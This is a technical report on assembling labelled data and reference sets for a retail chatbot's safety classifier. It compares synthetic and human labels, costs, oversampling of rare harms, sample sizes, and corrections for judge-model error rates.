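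Purely synthetic training did much worse with a later dataset from the same group, *SynBullying* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2025). The authentic data was ten conversations, totalling 2,192 messages, in which teenagers acted out bullying scenarios. GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 each wrote 40 conversations from the same scenarios, and GPT-4o labelled all of them. The team trained a classifier with 110 million parameters on each set and tested it on the authentic messages.

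| Training data | F1 for harmful messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 68.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 53.7% |
| Grok-2 | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 53.4% | 71.9% |
| Authentic and GPT-4o | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| Authentic and Grok-2 | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Authentic and Llama 3.3 | 68.7% | 81.2% |

The results from synthetic data alone are even weaker than they look. People labelled 664 of the 2,192 authentic messages harmful, so flagging every message would give an F1 of 46.5%, and flagging none would give an accuracy of 69.7%. Combining the two kinds of data helped only with Llama's conversations, where it raised F1 by just half a point.

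Labelling errors are probably not the main cause. On the authentic messages, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the human ones with a kappa of 0.63, not far below the 0.69 between people. The generated messages differed much more from the authentic ones. An automatic toxicity tool flagged 19% of the authentic messages, 2% of GPT-4o's, 40% of Grok's and 15% of Llama's. Llama's conversations, which came closest on this measure, also made the best training data. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, examined the same generated conversations in more detail and similarly found that GPT-4o softened the bullying, Grok exaggerated it, and Llama came closest but blurred the differences between bullies, victims and bystanders.

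GPT-4o produced about the right share of harmful messages, so checking the balance of labels would not have revealed the problem, but comparing the texts would have. These results come from older models and only ten authentic conversations, so they are little help in choosing a generator now.

If the texts are the problem, machine labels on real text may be a better substitute for human data than generated text is. A study of media bias by Horych and colleagues, described in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), gives some support for this. They had language models produce 48,330 labels by majority vote, and classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as classifiers trained on expert-labelled datasets. But the machine-labelled dataset was roughly ten times as large, so the result shows that many cheap labels can match fewer expensive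 ones, not that the labels are equally good.

### What chatbot safety classifiers lose without one source

The nearest evidence for chatbot safety classifiers comes from ablations, in which a team removes one part of the training data and retrains the classifier. *WildGuard* (2024) reports several for its classifier, whose training prompts come from language models, real users and human writers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, ran ablations on a classifier that covers finance, medicine and law. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, tested a classifier for the games platform Roblox.

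| Classifier | Data removed | What the test measured | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildGuard* | Prompts from real users | Real users' prompts in ToxicChat | Down 10.3 points |
| *WildGuard* | Generated adversarial prompts | Adversarial prompts | Down more than 8.4 points |
| ExpGuard | Human-written data | Harmful responses | From 78.5% to 73.9% |
| Roblox Guard | Generated examples for Roblox's policy | Responses labelled by Roblox's policy experts | From 79.6% to 20.3% |

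In both WildGuard rows, the classifier does worse without the training data that most resembles the test. The Roblox result is the most extreme case. Roblox's policy has rules that general safety datasets rarely cover, such as those against directing users to other platforms or asking for donations. Roblox gave the policy to a language model, which wrote prompts that might lead a chatbot to break each rule. Without those examples, the classifier had little to learn the rules from. The retailer's rules about ladders and light switches are just as unusual, so generated examples will probably help its classifier more than a large public dataset would.

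None of these is a matched comparison, because removing a source also makes the training set smaller. They also mostly compare who wrote the text, not who labelled it. In ExpGuard, for example, three language models assigned the categories to the human-written prompts too, so the drop of 4.6 points doesn't measure the value of human labels. A direct test would be to train the same classifier twice on the same responses, once with human labels and once with machine labels, and score both versions against separate expert labels. The retailer could run that test on its own data for little more than the cost of the human labels.

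### When the judgement is subjective

Synthetic data may be less useful for subjective judgements. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) found that models trained on synthetic data did worse on more subjective tasks and, within a task, on the examples that people found more subjective. The paper suggests this is because the generated text was particularly uniform on those tasks. The test labels may also partly explain the result, because a single "correct" label means less when people disagree.

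For sarcasm, Pecher and colleagues found that classifiers trained on human data scored up to 4 F1 points higher than those trained on synthetic data, a gap no larger than in their other English and German results. Adding more examples of either kind hardly helped. Sarcasm may therefore be difficult to learn from a few hundred examples, whether people or models write them.

For the retailer, the difference matters within a single policy. A generator can write many versions of bad advice about drain cleaner, and these can be labelled from the chemistry. Whether a joke about an older customer is offensive depends on who reads it, so the retailer should use its human labels on cases like this first.

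### Equal amounts of money

A human label can cost a hundred times as much as a synthetic one, so *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of data at equal budgets rather than equal numbers of examples. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which is better. Such pairs train a chatbot to write better responses, and the study does not involve a safety classifier.

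The estimate of $1.30 for a human-labelled pair comes from an earlier project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 attempts to make chatbots misbehave. It covers labour only. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarising, and nearly all of that went on labelling. For helpfulness, a small model wrote the conversations for about $16, while a larger one compared each pair of responses 32 times, for $1,053 in total. Comparing each pair only once would have cut the price by more than 95%.

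Banerjee and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had another language model compare their responses with reference responses. With budgets of $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data for helpfulness. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, and further spending did little or made the model worse. $1,000 bought either 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

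Human data caught up with synthetic data only when the team spent $13,000 on 10,000 pairs. The best human source then beat the best synthetic result for helpfulness with two of the three models, but did not for summarising with any of them. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, got worse at first. Its responses won 41% of comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs and 53% after 12,000.

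The source of the human data also mattered. Training on preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments made all three models worse, even after the team filtered the data by topic and score. Training on data from annotators who followed written guidelines gave steady improvement. The retailer should be cautious about treating customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as human safety labels, since a customer may like dangerous advice that sounds helpful.

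The prices are more useful to the retailer than the win rates, because a chatbot in training copies the style of its examples, whereas a classifier only has to tell safe examples from unsafe ones. The generator also had only 8 billion parameters, and Banerjee and colleagues expect that a stronger one could change the results.

### Why the studies differ on mixing

Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better single source, and sometimes worse than both. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, while human data alone won 59% and the best synthetic result won 72%. This seems to contradict the finding that 125 human examples help.

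| | Ashok and May | *Synthetic vs. Gold* | Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking claims, answering questions | Classifying messages | Writing responses |
| What stayed fixed | Number of examples | Number of examples, or the authentic data | Dollars |
| Source of the test answers | People | People | A language model |
| Synthetic share in the mixtures | Up to 97.5% | Half, or extra data on top | About 40% to 87% |
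| Result of mixing | Better than synthetic data alone | Slightly worse at equal size, slightly better as an addition | Usually worse than the better single source |

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compared their mixtures with different baselines. Ashok and May showed that a mixture beats purely synthetic data of the same size, but it generally didn't beat the same amount of purely human data. Banerjee and colleagues compared their mixtures with whichever did better alone, human or synthetic data. They never tested a synthetic dataset with a few human examples added, but they name small amounts of targeted human data as something to test next. At their helpfulness prices, Ashok and May's mixture of 125 human and 4,875 synthetic examples would cost about $212, 77% of it for human data.

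The scoring may also have affected the results. Human training data may have an advantage when people set the test answers, because it reflects the same habits, and synthetic data may have an advantage when a language model judges the responses, because another language model chose which responses to imitate. Banerjee and colleagues compared their judge with two people on 50 pairs of responses per task, and it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. That makes a large bias less likely, but 50 pairs are too few to exclude a smaller one.

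None of this fully explains why some mixtures did worse than both single sources. One plausible reason is that a chatbot trained on two styles of writing learns neither well. A classifier doesn't generate text, so it may not have this problem. The small losses and gains in *Synthetic vs. Gold* are consistent with that.

Whether "a little human data goes a long way" can also depend on prices. Ashok and May estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. The table uses their median estimates and Banerjee and colleagues' prices, at which 200 human examples cost $260.

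| Dataset | Synthetic examples that match 200 human ones | Cost at $0.0102 each | Cost at $0.0194 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | $2 | $5 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | $61 | $117 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | $172 | $328 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | $376 | $716 |

Synthetic data would be cheaper for three of the four datasets at the lower price and for two at the higher one. Even if a human-labelled example is as useful as 85 synthetic ones, as on WANLI, synthetic data is still cheaper when the human-labelled example costs 127 times as much. These figures are rough because the prices come from a different task and the estimates from a fitted curve. For FairyTaleQA, the mean estimate is 281,951, almost eight times the median, and Ashok and May suggest that human data may achieve results there that no amount of synthetic data can.

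### What $5,000 buys

At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, $5,000 would buy 3,846 human examples or about 258,000 to 490,000 synthetic ones. But those prices don't account for the retailer's main difficulty, which is that unsafe responses are rare. In the cyberbullying data, by contrast, 30% of the authentic messages were harmful.

Suppose a qualified reviewer costs $60 an hour and reads one response a minute, so each reading costs $1. The table shows what the retailer would pay for each unsafe training example.

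| Method | Cost per unsafe example |
|---|---|
| Read random responses from the log | $500 |
| Have the judge model screen 20,000 responses, half of them mentioning chemicals, electricity or ladders, then read the 346 it flags | About $2.50 |
| Generate an unsafe response and its safe counterpart | About $0.04 |

Reading responses at random would use the whole budget to find ten unsafe ones. Half of the screened sample comes from the riskiest topics, so it contains 164 unsafe responses, compared with about 40 in a random sample. The judge flags 148 of them, and screening and reading cost $376 in total. Finding real unsafe examples this way is about 200 times cheaper than reading at random, if the judge is as accurate as assumed earlier. Generated examples cost almost nothing, so the retailer can buy as many as are useful and still spend nearly all its money on human labelling.

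The reference set, the real responses that the retailer keeps for testing, needs more careful labels. Suppose two reviewers each spend three minutes on a response, and the specialist spends five minutes on each disagreement. Each response costs $6, plus $5 if the reviewers disagree. At that rate, two readings of the 6,707 examples behind the AI Security Institute's advice classifier would cost about $40,000. The retailer can afford 400 responses. If its reviewers disagree on 12% of them, as they did at the end of the pilot, the retailer could divide its budget like this:

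| Order | Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference set of 400 logged responses, with 48 disagreements settled | $2,640 |
| 2 | Judge model's verdicts on 20,000 other logged responses, half of them from the riskiest topics | $30 |
| 3 | 2,000 generated responses, half of them unsafe | $39 |
| 4 | One quick reading of the 346 flagged responses and the 172 generated ones with disputed labels | $518 |
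| 5 | Quick readings of 1,773 more responses, chosen after the first round of training | $1,773 |

More than half the budget goes to a reference set that the classifier never learns from, because the studies above disagree too much for the retailer to predict which training data will work for its log. It needs the reference set to find out. Even a weak classifier is useful if the retailer has tested it well enough to know how far to trust it. Without that test, the retailer might report an unsafe rate that is several times too high or too low.

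Paying for the reference set first also protects its funding. A team can spend any amount on training, so one that leaves testing until last may have little money left for it. The retailer also has to set aside the responses in the reference set before training starts, so that the classifier cannot memorise them.

The size of the reference set depends on how precise the results need to be. If 100 of the 400 responses are unsafe and the classifier catches 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 83% to 94%. With half as many responses, the interval would be about 79% to 96%.

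The plan is much more sensitive to reviewers' pay than to model prices. If the judge and the generator cost ten times as much, the retailer would lose about 620 of the 1,773 readings in the last row. If reviewers cost $120 an hour, the reference set alone would cost $5,280, and the retailer would have to make it smaller or find more money.

The retailer should spend the last $1,773 on labels for responses that are hard for the classifier, such as those that score near the threshold or that the classifier and the judge label differently. It can buy these labels a few hundred at a time and hold back a fifth of each batch to test whether the classifier is still improving. It should not use the reference set for this, because choosing between versions of the classifier by their reference scores would inflate the chosen version's score. If two batches in a row bring no improvement, the remaining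 money would be better spent on enlarging the reference set.

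## What a realistic labelled dataset needs

The retailer's $5,000 plan pays for a reference set of 400 responses and about 2,300 quick readings for training. It does not settle which responses to read or what to record about each one. A team could start from this specification:

| Include or record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Responses from the real chatbot, in several versions | Each version has its own habits, and the classifier will have to judge the next one |
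| The whole conversation before each response | An earlier message can make harmless advice dangerous |
| Ordinary traffic, such as questions about deliveries | It makes up most of the log, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms |
| Refusals, including clumsy or offensive ones | A refusal may name the same dangers as unsafe advice |
| Borderline responses, both safe and unsafe | The classifier has no other way to learn where the line is |
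| Every harm category and language in scope | A good average can hide a category that the classifier always misses |
| Severity level | The retailer can move its cutoff later without new labels |
| Each reviewer's vote, with codes for the reviewer and the batch | A majority label hides disputes, and the codes reveal reviewers' habits |
| Who or what wrote the text and gave the label | Different sources make different errors |
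| Policy version and date | A label can be right under one version and wrong under the next |
| Chance of selection | Without it, the retailer cannot work back from the sample to the log |
| Permission to use the conversation, and a deletion date | Customers' messages contain personal details |

The retailer also has to store the text of its chatbot conversations. Failure First, a small organisation, reports that it could use only 5,569 (10.3%) of its 53,831 machine-graded evaluation results to train a safety classifier, because most of the rest were telemetry records without usable text. The stored text has to include messages from before the last exchange. OpenAI describes signs of risk in ChatGPT conversations as subtle and sometimes spread across messages, and a customer may mention bleach six messages before asking about drain cleaner.

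A set of only difficult cases gives misleading error rates. OpenAI built some of its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. But a set of ordinary traffic contains hardly any unsafe responses, so the retailer needs both sets and should report their results separately.

The retailer can also look for gaps in its dataset. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, describe an expert-labelled test set for the image-sharing site. They sort the site's content into 256 groups by appearance and check how many groups the set covers. They also train a model to predict whether an item is already in the set, and send experts the items it rates least likely to be there, because those are least like what the set contains. Using the same methods on text, the retailer might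 find that its dataset has no responses about paint stripper.

Severity levels help explain disagreements as well as set cutoffs. When Ferrao and colleagues compared labels on a four-point harm scale for 225 prompts, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. If one of the retailer's reviewers chooses 0 and another chooses 3, one of them has probably misread the response.

The retailer should check that its privacy notice and the law allow it to reuse messages that customers sent to the chatbot for help with a drain. When it removes names, addresses and order numbers, it should keep details that affect the label, such as a customer's age. A code that links each row to the original conversation lets the retailer delete the row if a customer asks. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues,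 2026) describes similar precautions at Pinterest, which restricts access to its samples and labels and limits how long it keeps them.

### How many responses a test needs

The number of unsafe responses in the reference set limits how precisely the retailer can measure sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is:

unsafe responses needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

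With an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this comes to 139 positives. At a base rate of 0.2%, reviewers would have to read about 69,500 random responses to find that many, which would take nearly 1,160 hours at a minute each. The table gives the same figures for other margins and for ten equally common harm categories.

| Margin | Unsafe responses | Random responses to read | Unsafe responses, ten categories | Random responses to read, ten categories |
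|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 17,500 | 350 | 175,000 |
| 5 points | 139 | 69,500 | 1,390 | 695,000 |
| 3 points | 385 | 192,500 | 3,850 | 1,925,000 |

The last figure is almost twice the size of the log. Measuring a less accurate classifier takes even more cases. For example, estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within 5 percentage points takes 323 unsafe responses. Covering more languages also multiplies the requirement, because ten categories in English and Spanish make 20 combinations.

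Harm categories are not equally common in real data. If offensive jokes make up 1% of the unsafe responses, the log contains only 20, so even reading all of it would not produce the 139 needed. For such a category, the retailer can accept a wider margin, collect responses for longer, or add generated cases and report them separately. Serious problems can be this rare. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, conversations related to mental health involve an estimated 0.07% to 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, although that is a share of users, not responses.

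By the same formula, estimating a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 safe responses. Half a point matters because, with 90% sensitivity, precision in the log would be 27% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and 11% at a rate of 1.5%. Since 99.8% of the log is safe, the retailer can run the classifier on 1,500 random responses from it and have reviewers read only the 18 or so that it flags. They would have to repeat this for each new version of the classifier.

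### Oversampling rare harms

Teams avoid most of the reading by oversampling, which means drawing suspicious cases at a higher rate than they occur in traffic. Meta says it would sample views in Facebook's groups at a higher rate than views in the main feed if people saw violations more often in groups.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight based on its views and on a risk score from an existing safety model:

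weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

With the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as weighting by views alone. Each of the retailer's responses has one reader, so only the part in brackets affects selection. With a constant of 0.01, a response that scores 0.90 is about 46 times as likely to enter the sample as one that scores 0.01. The constant also gives a response that scores zero some chance of selection.

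Too much oversampling can make an estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, adding the risk score to the weight made the confidence interval for the violation rate about 46% narrower, but using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. Violations with low scores then had very little chance of selection, and any that was selected counted for so many others that it dominated the estimate.

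The retailer has to record each response's chance of selection because oversampling distorts simple counts. In the sample of 20,000 described earlier, responses about chemicals, electricity or ladders had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, and all others had a 1 in 90 chance. The sample contains about 164 unsafe responses, so a simple count gives an unsafe rate of 0.8%, four times the true rate. Counting each of the roughly 160 from the riskiest topics as 10 and each of the four or so others as 90 gives the correct total of about 2,000.

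For its reference set, the retailer could have the judge model screen another 20,000 responses, again half from the riskiest topics, and draw 400 of them like this:

| Judge's verdict and topic | Screened | Drawn | Unsafe responses expected | Responses in the log that each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, risky topic | 242 | 160 | 95 | 15 |
| Flagged, other topic | 104 | 80 | 3 | 117 |
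| Not flagged, risky topic | 9,758 | 80 | 0.1 | 1,220 |
| Not flagged, other topic | 9,896 | 80 | Almost none | 11,133 |

This gives about 98 unsafe responses, close to the 100 the retailer had hoped for. But the judge flagged nearly all of them as unsafe.

### Harms that the screening misses

*AICompanionBench* has a stronger form of this problem, because models selected everything that a person read. The dataset began as 43,851 excerpts from conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. Three language models screened all of them, and three more screened the 8,666 excerpts that at least two of the first three had labelled unsafe. One researcher then read 2,295 excerpts that at least four of the six models had labelled unsafe, and kept 2,123.

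Nobody read the 35,185 excerpts that failed the first screening, so a harm that two of the three models overlooked could not enter the benchmark. If 1% of those excerpts were unsafe, the benchmark would be missing about 350 unsafe excerpts, the ones hardest for models to detect. A person could have estimated the number missed by reading a random sample of the rejected excerpts. If none in a sample of 300 were unsafe, then probably fewer than 1% of all the rejected excerpts were.

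The screening also affected the safe conversations. The benchmark labels 465 conversations "no harm", and the screening apparently flagged all of them wrongly. Mistral-medium-3 wrongly flagged 417 of them (90%), but it would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary conversations. The published figures do not quite fit the description of the screening. If at least four of the six screening models had flagged each of the 465 conversations, their false-positive rates on this set would average at least 67%, but they average 45%. The researchers may have counted flags differently in the screening and in the final test.

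The retailer's classifier could look better than it is for the same reason. Suppose it catches 95% of the unsafe responses that the judge flags and 45% of those that the judge misses. Since the judge misses one in ten unsafe responses, the classifier's true sensitivity is 90%, but a reference set chosen by the judge would give an estimate of about 95%. The gap would be wider if the classifier had learned from the judge's labels and missed more of the same responses.

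Even on the riskiest topics, only about 1 in 610 unflagged responses is unsafe, so finding ten by reading at random would take roughly 100 hours. The retailer can find some of them faster with a judge from another model family, a search for pairs of products that react with each other, or a list of recalled tools. It should record how it found each unsafe response, because a classifier that does well on those the first judge flagged and badly on the others probably misses the same kinds of response as that judge.

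### More responses or more reviewers

If the retailer can pay for 1,200 readings, it could have one reviewer read 1,200 responses, three reviewers read the same 400, or twelve reviewers read the same 100. If a quarter of the responses are unsafe and the classifier's sensitivity is 90%, the margin of error on the sensitivity estimate would be about 3, 6 or 12 percentage points, respectively. Extra reviewers make each label more reliable but don't reduce the uncertainty from having few unsafe responses.

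Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice. They compared two models with human ratings, made one model slightly worse, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably reveal the difference. For chatbot conversations from the DICES dataset, the answer depended on the measure:

- For accuracy against the majority vote, 1,000 ratings were enough, and one rating per conversation worked best.
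- For a measure that compares the full spread of votes, 500 ratings were enough, with 80 ratings per conversation.

The second design covers only about six conversations, which may be enough to tell two simulated models apart but could not cover ten kinds of harm. Pandita and colleagues also did not collect new ratings to test their results.

Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks* that three to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice is for teams that want to capture the range of human opinion. For agreement with a majority vote, they too recommend more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a study of emotion labels, also found that spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budgets it tested.

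A strict reviewer tends to be strict about everything, which complicates the calculation. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, allowed for this in data where the same small group had rated each batch of 20 social media comments. The number of ratings needed to detect the worse model by its accuracy then rose from 500 to 2,500. The retailer should therefore mix its reviewers instead of giving one pair all the electrical advice. It also needs the reviewer and batch codes to check for such habits later. *Who and What?* (2026) found no batch codes in any of the datasets it examined.

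More votes per item are worth collecting if the classifier has to predict disagreement. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on votes from up to 100 people about whether one sentence follows from another. The models needed about 10 votes per item to match the general spread of opinion, but 20 to 50 to learn which items people dispute. Training on vote shares barely changed accuracy against the majority label (77.8%, compared with 76.9% for ordinary training).

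The retailer can use the two reviewers and the specialist already in its budget for most of its reference set. Additional non-specialist reviewers may improve accuracy only slightly. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three non-experts was only 3.6 points more accurate than a single non-expert, judged against experts' labels. But the retailer could ask ten or more people to label a few dozen jokes and other subjective cases.

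### Keeping near-copies apart

If the data is split at random, near-copies can inflate the test score for real responses as well as generated ones. Suppose the chatbot gave almost the same drain-cleaner answer to five customers, and the retailer puts a random 80% of its responses into the training data. If one of the five is in the test data, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data.

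*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) measured the effect on a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. With a random split, the model scored 80.0 on the held-out photographs but 61.5 on a separate test set. When the researchers kept similar photographs on the same side of the split, the scores were 70.0 and 62.5. The model was hardly better, but the held-out score was much less inflated. The gap may be larger or smaller for text.

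The retailer should therefore split its real responses by source, as it does its generated ones, and keep all answers to a prompt and all responses from one conversation in the same split. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI tutors, follows this rule by grouping variants of the same question into families, then assigning 18 families per subject to development and 42 to testing.

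Splitting by source can miss copies that come from different sources. *bioLeak* (2026) found thousands of near-duplicate pairs in biological data, including some from different studies. A similarity check can catch these. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a safety model for AI agents, used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning, to find the closest training example for each test example. Comparing only the users' instructions, it found that at least 99.7% of the test examples had a similarity below 0.90 to their closest training example. The retailer could have someone inspect the pairs above that level and remove true copies from the training data.

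Splitting by chatbot version answers a different question, which is how the classifier will cope with the next update. Suppose the retailer puts 1,000 customer questions to four versions of the chatbot and holds out 200 questions and the newest version:

| | Three older versions | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| 800 training questions | 2,400 responses for training | 800 responses that test a new version on familiar questions |
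| 200 held-out questions | 600 responses that test familiar versions on new questions | 200 responses that test both changes together |

If the classifier does badly only on the 200 responses in the last cell, neither change alone explains the problem. If it also does badly on the 800, the new version's style is a likely cause.

### When to refresh the set

The retailer should add new responses after each major chatbot update, when it starts selling a new kind of product, and at regular intervals in between. It should keep every old version of the test set unchanged, or it will not know whether a score changed because of the classifier or because of the test set.

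Tian and colleagues use old and new items to monitor the language model that labels Pinterest's content. A lower score on newly added items suggests that the content has changed. If the same model with the same instructions scores differently on an old version of the set, that suggests a technical fault.

When the policy changes, Tian and colleagues have experts relabel the whole dataset and compare the new labels with the old ones before changing any model. If the retailer banned instructions for wiring sockets, this comparison would show how many "safe" labels had changed to "unsafe", and whether reviewers had started to reject other electrical advice by mistake.

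### Rough sizes for three uses

A pilot needs only enough responses to reveal serious problems. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested instructions for a judge model on 100 conversations from four sources, 48 of which had at least one problem. An independent annotator matched the reference labels on 71 of the 100, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 79% for the agreement rate. Researchers can use a set of that size to identify a bad classifier, but it is too small to show which of two good ones is better.

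An internal tool that ranks responses for staff can tolerate more errors than a safeguard that blocks responses before anyone has checked them. The numbers below are rough estimates, not published standards. The reference set estimates mostly follow from the arithmetic above, while the training estimates are less certain because they depend on how hard the policy is to learn.

| | Pilot | Internal tool | Deployed safeguard |
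|---|---|---|---|
| Human-reviewed training responses | 200 | 2,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Unsafe responses in the reference set | 35 to 50 | 140 in total | 140 for each main harm category and at least 35 for each rare one |
| Safe responses in the reference set | 50 to 65 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Random responses for measuring false alarms, with reviewers reading only those flagged | 500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
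| Reviewers for each reference response | 2 | 2, and a specialist for disagreements | 2, and a specialist for disagreements; 10 or more for subjective cases |
| Reviewers in total | 2 or 3 | 3 to 5 | 10 or more |

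## Testing the classifier and correcting the rates it reports

If the retailer tests its classifier on generated responses, which cost about two cents each, it will measure how well the classifier reproduces the generator's labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose it generates 2,000 responses, trains on 1,600 and tests on the other 400. The generator applies the rule about ladders incorrectly and mislabels one response in ten, always in the same way. A classifier that reproduces all these errors will score 100%, while one that follows the written policy will score only 90%. Mazza and Levi's classifier likewise did much better on generated cases than on human-curated ones.

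Having other models check the labels does not solve this. In *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, Praharaj and Kasundra (2025) wanted to test safety models on the harm categories of Llama Guard 3 but found no public dataset that used them. They generated items that each broke at least two or three of the rules. Three language models labelled every item, and Praharaj and Kasundra kept only the items for which at least two models matched the intended label. They call the remaining 2,300 items a "gold standard", although only models had labelled them. The table gives F1 scores from the scoring method they recommend.

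| Model | Generated items | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.42 |

All three models did much worse on BeaverTails, whose labels come from people. Part of the gap is probably due to BeaverTails having different harm categories. The generated set was also easier by construction, because it excluded any item that most of the labelling models got wrong. One of the models in the pipeline belongs to the same Llama family as the three in the table, so they may share its mistakes. Every item in the generated set breaks a rule, so the set can't be used to measure how often a model flags safe text.

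### A test on the retailer's own log

The retailer can test its classifier on the log without knowing the correct label for every response. Suppose a new, stricter classifier flags 2,500 of the 1,000,000 responses. Reviewers read a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the rest.

| | In the log | Read | Found unsafe | Estimated unsafe in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,500 | 500 | 240 | 1,200 |
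| Not flagged | 997,500 | 3,750 | 3 | 798 |

Precision is 240 out of 500, or 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 52%. Estimated sensitivity is 1,200 / (1,200 + 798), or 60%, but this figure is much less certain because it depends on three misses, each representing 266 responses in the log. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the classifier may have missed as few as 165 unsafe responses or as many as 2,330. Its sensitivity could therefore be roughly 34% to 88%, and the unsafe rate could be 0.14% to 0.35%.

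Even if the reviewers had found no misses, the retailer could not claim a sensitivity of 100%. When a sample of n responses contains no misses, the true rate of misses could easily be as high as 3 / n. Here that would be 0.08%, or about 800 missed responses, so the retailer could claim only that sensitivity was probably above 60%.

Reading ten times as many unflagged responses would take 625 hours and, if the reviewers found 30 misses, would narrow the interval to between 51% and 69%. The retailer can instead narrow the interval by taking more of its 3,750 readings from the riskiest topics. If the classifier misses the same share of unsafe responses on every topic, about 640 of the 800 misses concern chemicals, electricity or ladders. Taking 1,500 readings from those topics and 2,250 from the rest would be about as good as doubling the number of random readings. Taking 3,000 from those topics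 and 750 from the rest would be no better than reading at random, because each miss found among the rest would then represent about 1,200 responses.

With so few misses, even a few mistakes by the reviewers can distort the miss rate. If they label one safe response in a thousand as unsafe, they will record almost four false misses in 3,750 readings, more than the three misses they found. The specialist should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes a few minutes.

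The retailer should also mix the flagged and unflagged responses and hide the classifier's verdicts from the labellers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which audits whether the titles language models recommend exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge model's verdict, and that this biased the human labels towards that verdict.

The whole test takes about 71 hours, or $4,250 at the earlier rate of $60 an hour. That is more than the retailer budgeted for its reference set, but this test also covers unsafe responses that the judge model missed.

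### Correcting a reported rate

Many evaluations report only the share of responses that a judge model flagged. That share depends heavily on the judge. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) found in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* that changing only the judge moved the reported success rate of one attack on a chatbot from 6% to 88%.

If the model's error rates are known, a simple correction is available. The flagged share consists of unsafe responses that the model caught and safe ones that it flagged by mistake:

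flagged share = sensitivity × unsafe rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − unsafe rate)

Solving for the unsafe rate gives the estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

unsafe rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 1.2% of the retailer's log. The corrected rate is 0.002 / 0.79, or about 0.25%, roughly a fifth of the reported rate.

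If the specificity is instead 0.985, the corrected rate is −0.003 / 0.785, or about −0.4%, which is impossible. A judge with that specificity would wrongly flag about 1.5% of safe responses, so it should have flagged more than 1.2% of the log. Either the error rates are wrong for this log or chance has affected one of the figures.

If reviewers check 1,500 safe responses and find that the judge flagged 15, the false-alarm rate could still be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.6%. The corrected unsafe rate could then be anywhere from zero to 0.74%, even if the retailer knew the sensitivity exactly.

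Researchers who apply the correction to judge models have run into the same problem:

- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue rested on three labels, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.
- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the correction works only when it matches at least 3.2% of pairs. The study sets any lower estimate to zero.
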